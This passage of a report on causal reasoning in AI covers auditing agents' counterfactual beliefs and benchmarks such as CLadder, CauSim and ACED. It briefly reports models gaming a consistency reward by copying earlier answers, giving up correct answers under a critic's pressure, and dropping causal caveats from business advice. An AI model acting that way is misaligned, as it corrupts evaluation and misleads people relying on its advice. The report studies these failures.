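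Some of those beliefs may be well founded. A pharmacology textbook might explain that a drug kills carriers of a certain gene by stopping an enzyme they depend on. A trial doesn't provide this knowledge of mechanisms, but researchers may have established it by studying the enzyme directly and testing carriers separately. A coroner's statement that a patient would have lived without the drug may have much weaker support, since nobody observed what would have happened if she hadn't taken it. A system that learns to predict such statements learns what coroners tend to conclude, whether or not they are right.

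Later training on the results of actions may not correct a mistaken counterfactual belief. Suppose a system has learned model A of the pill from text, but model B is true. It will predict every recovery rate correctly and earn the same reward as a system with model B, so its success is no evidence that its counterfactual beliefs are right. Richens and Everitt observe that researchers also disagree about how language models answer causal questions and whether this counts as real causal reasoning.

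### What an observer can infer

An observer has less information than the agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, treat an agent as if it maximised expected utility according to its own structural causal model, without claiming that such a model literally exists inside it. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from this model. The agent is *grounded* if the model correctly predicts the effects of each possible decision in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer can see those effects but not the model.

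In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It correctly predicts that 40% of patients will do well on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1, as well as each patient group's blood pressure. An observer who has seen this tries to predict which treatment the AI will choose for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Under one causal model that fits everything the observer has seen, 20% of these patients would do well on treatment 0 and 80% on treatment 1. Under another that also fits, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, and so cannot predict its choice.

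The range of possible beliefs widens if the observer assumes less about the agent. The figures below are limits on how much better the agent could expect treatment 1 to be.

| The observer's assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's predictions are correct and its goal is known | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Its predictions may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| Its goal is a stand-in that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 | 0.82 |

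Assumptions about the causal structure, or observations of the AI in more environments, narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that some variable will behave differently, and not how, its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

All of this uncertainty concerns rung two. The investigator in Richens and Everitt's proof avoids it by observing the agent's decisions in every altered environment. An ordinary observer could avoid some of it by testing the AI on patients who take the second drug.

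### Beliefs about fairness

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour reveals an agent's beliefs about the fairness of its decisions. They adapt a definition by Matt Kusner and colleagues, under which a decision is fair to someone if it would have been equally good for them had they belonged to a different group. For people in group z₀ and context c, the *counterfactual fairness gap* of decision d is

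E[Y(d, z₁) | z₀, c] − E[Y(d) | z₀, c],

where Y is a utility between 0 and 1, and both averages come from the agent's own model. The observer can estimate the second average, m. But the first could be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −m and 1 − m, an interval of width one.

Suppose an AI recruiter forwards job applications and earns 1 for each interview invitation. Employers invite 40% of the applicants with women's names and a given set of qualifications. The AI may believe that none of these women would have got an invitation under a man's name, or that all of them would. The gap between their invitation rate under a man's name and their actual rate is therefore anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. This interval includes zero whatever the actual rate, so behaviour can never show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair. Nor can it show that the agent believes they are nearly fair,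 because one end of the interval is always at least 0.5 from zero.

The fairness gap combines a person's actual group with their outcome under a different one, which puts it on rung three in Pearl's notation. But the proof shows that the observer is missing only the effect of setting the protected attribute. An auditor could find that effect here by sending out a random sample of the women's applications under men's names. If employers invited 55% of them, the true gap would be 0.15. An agent whose model correctly predicted these results would also have to believe the gap was 0.15. An auditor cannot change a person's actual sex or race in this way.

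Bellot and colleagues contrast this with an interventional measure, the *direct discrimination gap*, which compares the utility of setting the attribute to each value while fixing all the other variables. They prove that behaviour places bounds on this gap, but their formulas imply an interval of width 2 − P(c), where P(c) is the share of cases in context c. This interval is always at least 1 wide and always includes zero. If 10% of applicants have the qualifications in question, the width is 1.9 out of a possible 2. Passive observation therefore reveals little about either gap, but an experiment that varied the names on applications could measure both.

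### Beliefs about harm

No experiment can do this for harm. If a good outcome scores 1 and a bad one 0, the expected harm of decision d compared with default d₀ is P(Y(d₀)=1, Y(d)=0). The probabilities of a good outcome under d₀ and d are p₀ and p₁. According to the formula printed in Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 6, the agent's belief about the harm lies between max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) and min(p₀, p₁).

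The proof correctly reduces harm to the probability that the outcome would be good under the default and bad under d, but then mistakenly gives the limits on P(Y(d₀)=1, Y(d)=1), the probability that both outcomes would be good. The standard limits on harm, given earlier, run from max(0, p₀ − p₁) to min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Suppose 80% of patients recover under the default and 90% recover with a treatment. The printed formula would give a probability of harm between 70% and 80%, which is impossible when only 10% of treated patients fail to recover. The standard formula gives a probability between 0 and 10%.

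The paper's broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because the agent's behaviour only narrows its belief to a range. One agent may believe that the treatment helps 10% of patients and harms nobody, while another believes that it helps 20% and harms 10%. Both predict the correct recovery rates, and both give the treatment if they want to maximise recoveries. The width of the range is the smallest of the four probabilities p₀, 1 − p₀, p₁ and 1 − p₁, so it is at most 1/2, which is the width for the original pill.

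An auditor can learn more from an agent's choices if the agent's objective includes harm. Suppose the agent gives harm an extra weight of 3, as in the harm-penalised utility described earlier. If it believes that the treatment harms a share h of patients, it scores treatment 0.1 − 3h higher than the default. The auditor could offer it a bonus for withholding the treatment and raise the bonus until it switched. If it switched at 0.04, its belief would be h = 0.02. But an agent with a weight of 6 and a belief of 0.01 would switch at the same point, so the auditor has to know the weight to work out the belief. Even then, the auditor learns only what the agent believes, which may be wrong.

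### What an auditor can verify

Suppose a regulator requires that a treatment chosen by an AI system harm no more than a share L of patients. Trial results can lead to three verdicts:

- The treatment passes if min(p₀, 1 − p₁) is at most L.
- It fails if p₀ − p₁ is greater than L.
- Otherwise the trial cannot decide.

With recovery rates of 80% and 90%, the treatment passes if the limit on patients harmed is 10%, but the trial cannot show whether it passes if the limit is 5%. A company could claim to meet the 5% limit, and no larger trial would confirm or refute the claim. A requirement that the system *believe* its treatments harm at most 5% of patients is no easier to check, because systems with different beliefs can make the same choices.

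The regulator could instead require that the system's choices not lower the recovery rate. A trial can test this interventional requirement, although model B of the pill would pass. The result applies only to conditions like those of the trial. As the medical AI shows, even a system that predicts all its effects correctly in one setting may make unexpected choices in another, so the auditor needs to test the settings where people will use it.

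Whether a fairness rule can be tested depends on whether the auditor can change the attribute. An auditor can change the name on an application, so a rule about names is testable even if it is phrased as a counterfactual. But an auditor can't test a rule about how someone's career would have gone had they been born into another group, so a regulator would have to accept causal assumptions or choose a different rule.

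### Looking inside the system

Access to a system's internals could reveal beliefs that do not affect its behaviour. If the system plans with an explicit simulator, an auditor can replay each simulated patient with and without the treatment, as described earlier. The replays would distinguish a system that believes the treatment harms nobody from one that believes it harms 10% of patients.

With an ordinary neural network, the auditor first has to find where it represents the relevant facts. Richens and Everitt describe work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data.

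Such methods can find knowledge that a system fails to act on, which a model extracted from its policy would miss. According to Richens and colleagues, they also have disadvantages. Researchers usually train a separate "probe" to read the network's activations, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or both. Probes also typically recover the current state of the world, not the rules by which it changes. To audit beliefs about harm, a probe would have to find how the network relates one patient's outcomes under two treatments. A network that only estimates a recovery rate for each treatment may have no such belief.

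Even by reading the network completely, an auditor would learn only what the system believes about its patients. If one system believes a treatment harms nobody and another believes it harms 10% of patients, the auditor still needs medical evidence to find out which is right.

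## How language models perform on each rung

Language models do very well on some tests of causal reasoning and no better than guessing on others, partly because the tests measure different abilities:

- computing an answer from a causal model that the question supplies;
- recognising which rung a question belongs to;
- noticing when the available information leaves the answer open;
- doing these things unprompted while acting or giving advice.

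In the pill example, if a question states the equations of model B, a language model only has to carry out abduction, action and prediction to find that the patient who died would have lived without the pill. If the question gives only the trial results, the right answer is that nobody can tell whether the patient would have lived. An agent in charge of handing out the pill has to come up with the question on its own.

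### Computing an answer from a given model

One of the most widely used benchmarks is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program generates a causal diagram with some probabilities, describes them in words, and computes the correct answer to a yes-or-no question about them. Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, illustrates the three kinds of question with coffee and exams:

- Rung one: Do students who drink more coffee tend to get better scores?
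- Rung two: Would students' scores improve if someone made them drink coffee before the exam?
- Rung three: Bob drank coffee and scored 85%. Would he have scored lower without it?

Some versions link unrelated things, such as ear shape and tar in the lungs. Others use invented words ("zory affects gwet"), so that a model cannot rely on facts about the world from its training.

In the original tests, GPT-4 with step-by-step instructions answered 70% of all the questions correctly, but only 62% of those on rung three. Guessing would get about half. Vamosi later gave all 10,112 questions to two open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Both write out a long chain of thought before they answer. He also had the two models criticise each other's answers and revise their own. The lower-rung figures below are calculated from the overall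 scores and the number of questions on each rung.

| Model | Rungs one and two together | Rung three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with step-by-step instructions (2023) | 75% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 84% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version, after debate | 92% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, after debate | 95% | 80% |

Rungs one and two have the same number of questions. So even if Qwen3 answered every rung-one question correctly before the debate, it must have scored at least 83% on rung two, 12 points above its score on rung three. For the DeepSeek model, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 68% on rung two, so it may have done equally well on rungs two and three.

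*Executable Counterfactuals* tested stronger models of the same period on short programs with hidden inputs. To answer a counterfactual question, a model first had to infer something about those inputs from what had happened. Models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were 25% to 40% less accurate on these questions than on interventional ones.

Newer models score higher on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and found that current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right. The gap between rungs may not have closed, because with CLadder's original mix of questions, a model could score 90% overall by getting everything right on the lower rungs and 73% on rung three. Clarke and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a high score reflects causal reasoning at all.

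### Shortcuts in CLadder

Many of CLadder's rung-two questions give how often an outcome occurs with and without a treatment, then ask whether imposing the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two numbers in a question gives the right answer almost every time, even in questions with as many as seven numbers. This rung-one comparison would fail in the clinic described at the start of this report, where the worse treatment has the better record, so CLadder must contain few questions of that sort.

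Simple statistical models can learn such patterns. A random forest, which combines many small decision trees, reached 87% using surface features of the text. Four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder started between 52% and 64%, and all passed 94% after fine-tuning on 16,000 examples. The models ranged from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate, which suggests that they were learning something easy. CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer commercial models may have picked up the same patterns in training.

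Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a causal calculation should need. Removing the background and the causal diagram lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when one or all of the probabilities were missing.

Some of this is less damning than it sounds. If a question says that 80% of patients recover without a treatment but omits the figure with treatment, a sensible reader would guess that the treatment lowers the recovery rate. Such guesses would be right 75% of the time if every pair of rates were equally likely. Other questions need no numbers. In one of CLadder's stories, talent and effort each help students get into an elite college, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. If the question is whether talent affects effort in this group, the answer is no whatever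 the correlation, because the diagram has no arrow between them.

Other results are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but was almost always wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It was right only 8% of the time on a nearly identical question about different variables. A model that was calculating from the stated probabilities should not be this sensitive to the wording or the choice of variables.

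High scores also failed to carry over to CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Several frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%, so CounterBench evidently has surface patterns of its own. This is a good reason not to treat a CLadder score as a measure of general ability. It does not show why the models failed, and such uniform scores from strong models could partly reflect the wording of the questions.

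### Training on simulated cases

A simulator can produce as many counterfactual cases as a developer wants. *Executable Counterfactuals* used such cases to train Qwen models on programs with simple branches, then tested them on programs with loops and on counterfactual maths problems. Reinforcement learning multiplied accuracy on code by 1.5 to 2 and also raised accuracy on the maths problems. Training the models to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised accuracy on problems like those in the training set but lowered it on the maths problems.

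*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) extended the idea to larger causal models. A language model writes each one as a Python program, adding one variable at a time. Running the program with a variable held fixed answers an interventional question. Answering a counterfactual question requires searching for noise values that reproduce the observed case, then rerunning the program with those values and the change. The model being trained reads the program and predicts the value of every variable. It is then fine-tuned on its correct solutions, starting with two variables and working up to eight.

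Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was trained only on programs with invented variable names. The table gives the share of interventional and counterfactual questions that each model answered correctly on its first attempt.

| Model | Invented names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
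| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The scores are low partly because an answer counts only if every variable is right, and the programs have up to ten. The gains from training carried over to medical programs, to prose descriptions of the same medical systems, and to causal problems from other researchers' benchmarks. On the prose descriptions, training on code alone worked better than training on prose alone, and training on both worked best. A 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from simulators it wrote itself as from those GPT-5 wrote. However, a newer model without this training beat the trained one on medical programs, so the method does not replace general improvements in models.

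The questions in *CauSim* always include the full causal model, so a language model trained on them gets better at working out what follows from given equations but does not learn which equations are true of a real drug. *CauSim* also focuses mainly on deterministic mechanisms. Astorga and colleagues leave for future work the questions where chance makes the counterfactual uncertain.

### Recognising what a question needs

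*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) measured how often models answer a rung-two question with rung-one reasoning, a mistake it calls "rung collapse". On 500 of CLadder's interventional questions, the rate ranged from 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47.6% for GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. More capable models had lower rates, and these figures may well overstate the problem in the latest models. But accuracy on CLadder would not reveal the mistake, because comparing observed rates often gives the right answer there.

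It is harder to test whether a model can identify a question with no settled answer by using yes-or-no questions, because the model has to pick yes or no either way. *CausalT5k* (2026) adds a third label, "Conditional", for counterfactuals that the story leaves open, such as when several sufficient causes were present. The label makes it possible to test for this ability, which the trial of the pill requires.

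Training methods can discourage this ability. When an observed case in *CauSim* fits several settings of the noise, the program computes the answer for each setting and accepts any of them. A model that confidently names one outcome gets full marks, even if the evidence allows two. This rule is convenient for teaching calculation, but an agent that has to report the limits of its evidence needs to learn to say when more than one answer is possible.

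*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that GPT models tended to see causal links in text where none existed, whereas Qwen models often refused to infer a cause even when the text gave enough evidence. A test therefore needs both questions where the text supports a causal link and questions where it does not. If the test only rewarded caution, a model could get full marks by always saying that it cannot tell.

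### Tests without an answer key

Most counterfactual questions that people care about have no known answer. Two recent tests try to evaluate models anyway.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *double counterfactual consistency*. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, it might work out the cost of 12 cakes at £3, then at £4, then at £3 again. The first and third answers should match, whether or not they are correct.

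Lin and colleagues tried this test on six small open models. On school maths problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. The reverse was generally true for questions about short Python functions. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised many of the maths problems. The maths pattern might also arise because three linked problems offer more chances for error than one. They also used the test as a filter, resampling until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved accuracy on altered maths problems for most models but had mixed effects on altered code problems.

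Consistency shows that a model can make a change and reverse it. It provides little evidence of rung-three knowledge, because a system using model A of the pill and one using model B would both return to their original answer. A model can also pass the test when its second answer is wrong. When the researchers used the test as a training reward, some models learned to copy the first answer into the third, and training had to stop early to prevent this.

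*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a benchmark of 220 open-ended questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. To grade each answer, GPT-5.4 breaks it into a graph of causal claims and checks whether the text clearly supports each link. It also scores the answer against a list of points that a good answer to that question should cover.

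GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Four other models scored between 52 and 56. All six models' causal links were sounder in science questions than in questions about history and society. The scores correlated fairly well with human judgements, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between one human and another. But the marker comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, and newer models have since replaced the two leaders. The ranking also depends on the test. In *CausalGame* (2026), which tests agents in games, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4.

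Wang and colleagues say their method checks whether an explanation is coherent and complete, not whether it is true, so a score of 65 does not mean that a third of an answer's causal claims were false. A fluent, well-structured account of how the pill killed a patient could score highly even if model A was right.

### Why models fail

One explanation is that remembered facts override the premise of the question. Wang and colleagues looked for this in answers that scored below 60 and found that between 14.5% (for GPT-5.5) and 38.8% of them drifted away from the premise, depending on the model. Missing or unsupported causal links were a more common problem for every model, appearing in 49% to 70% of these answers.

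Language models often do better when the content is familiar. *Caliper* (2026) took CLadder questions that agree with common sense and hid the variable names. Five small models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on rung two and 2.7 on rung three. The loss on rung three may be smaller because the reported scores there were already only a few points above chance. In *CauSim*, GPT-5.5 did much better with medical names than with invented ones. When a question's premise agrees with world knowledge, that knowledge can help a model answer correctly, so it is hard to tell whether the model reasoned or remembered.

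Arithmetic slips are another possible cause. In one error that Lin and colleagues examined, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model decided that 55 was at least as large as 63. In other cases the calculations were correct, but the model failed to undo its own change to the question. Astorga and colleagues avoided probability calculations by using variables with a few discrete values, but GPT-5.5 still missed more than half of the questions with invented names. Arithmetic therefore cannot explain most of those errors, although keeping track of ten interacting variables is hard for other reasons.

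Some apparent mistakes may come from ambiguous questions, such as a dice-game question that leaves open whether the roll would have been the same. *CauSim* marks any outcome compatible with the evidence as correct, so ambiguity cannot explain the errors it reports. Ambiguity could still explain some errors on CounterBench and on open-ended questions.

The most fundamental explanation for these failures would be that the language model has no causal model to reason with. *CauSim* rules this out for its own questions by supplying a causal model, so the failures there must come from working through it incorrectly. On CLadder, the deletions by Clarke and colleagues suggest that language models often ignore the causal diagram they are given. Neither experiment shows whether a language model can build a correct causal model from evidence, which requires a test where it has to investigate.

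Letting a language model write and run code changes which of these problems matter. A Python interpreter can compute the correct answer to every *CauSim* question, so a language model with access to one only needs to set up the right run. When the information comes in prose, the hard part is translating it into code. Qwen2.5-7B turned a clinical scale for strokes into a correct program in 20 of 100 attempts when it wrote the whole program at once, and in 52 when it worked step by step. Stronger models should do better. But code cannot supply information that the evidence lacks, such as whether model A or model B of the pill is right.

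### Caution that depends on the request

A model may understand the limits of its evidence but leave them out of its advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. In one, companies that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs on average, though they may have differed from other companies in size and industry. Half of the prompts asked for an academic examination of the data from a causal perspective, and the other half asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting.

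Each of the 480 responses counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. The last column below comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura followed the first reply to each practical prompt with one sentence asking the model to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships.

| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | After the reminder |
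|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all of the cautious advice came from one scenario, whose prompt asked how the company should judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, where the prompt asked for a recommendation or for help explaining one, only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. The models could identify the problems, since they did so after a reminder that named none of them.

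The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because only the academic prompt asked for causal scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.7 also did all the scoring, and Okumura checked only 50 of Claude's own practical responses by hand, agreeing with 90% of the scores. Even so, a manager who is about to cut staff needs the warning more than an academic does, and is less likely to ask for it. All six scenarios concern the difference between rungs one and two, so they do not show how models advise people on rung-three questions.

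Social pressure can also make a model give up a correct causal judgement. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested models on 1,000 short cases, each with a trap such as confounding or reverse causation. After a model answered, another model criticised its reasoning without access to the right answer. Models abandoned correct answers in 30.1% of the causal cases, compared with 2.1% in maths. About half of the errors the critic detected remained after revision. When the critic named the trap and made the model draw a causal diagram first, accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 8.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell by 2.2 for GPT-4o.

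These models are old, and the figures should not be applied to their successors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to abandon 17% of its correct answers when GPT-4o was the judge, but 33% when the stronger GPT-5.2 judged the same responses. This discrepancy is a more lasting result than the figures themselves, because any study that uses one language model to mark another may have a similar problem.

### From answering to acting

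An agent that has to fix something must decide for itself which causal questions to ask. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated systems such as greenhouses and hospital wards. Something has gone wrong in the system, and the agent can run up to 15 experiments on about 25 controls before it recommends a fix. The simulator applies the fix and measures how much of the possible improvement it achieves. To pass, the agent must achieve at least 90% of that improvement and correctly describe the cause. The roles of the controls are random, so background knowledge helps little.

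GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models passed in less than 4%. The benchmark also has simpler questions that specify the causal effect to investigate. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of these right with at least one version of the agent.

Doing well on the specified questions did not predict success at repairs. Using the same agent design, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of the specified questions right and GPT-6 Astra only 62%, but Astra was by far the better repairer. (The questions allowed four turns and the repairs 32, which probably affected the two models differently.)

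Chen and colleagues found that the two GPT-6 models identified a control that mattered, and moved it in the helpful direction, in almost 90% of cases, but tried a fix that worked in only about half of their investigations. In the rest, they had usually missed a second control or the right dose. Agents that tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time but explained it correctly in only 55% of cases. The agents normally saw only their own notes and the latest result. Giving Astra the full history raised its pass rate from 41% to 56%.

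A simple procedure that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of cases, nearly matching Astra's 53%. Fixing the problem therefore often did not require a causal description of it. Access to code raised Astra's accuracy on the benchmark's causal decisions from 64% to 77% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 64% to 37%, partly because writing code used up limited turns.

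In one type of case, as in model B of the pill, a treatment helps one group and harms another. The agent has to find a measurable marker that separates the groups and treat only those who benefit. No language model repaired more than 6% of these systems, but each system also had a second, unrelated fault. In three cases, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly whom to treat and failed because it did not fix the other fault, so the low score does not show that agents overlook the harm.

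All of this is on rung two, because every recommendation is judged by its average effect in the simulator. None of the tests in this section shows whether a model that answers rung-three questions well uses that ability when it decides how to act. A direct test could use Mueller and Pearl's example of a drug that harms some men but no women. Researchers could give a model the trial results and the records and ask what share of each sex the drug harms. In a separate task, they could put the model in charge of a simulated clinic and see whether it treats the two sexes differently. They could also remove the records and see whether the model reports that the trial alone can't determine the answer. The clinic's instructions would have to specify how much weight to give to harm. Otherwise, an agent that agreed with Dawid and Senn would treat everyone, just as an agent that had never noticed the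 harm would.
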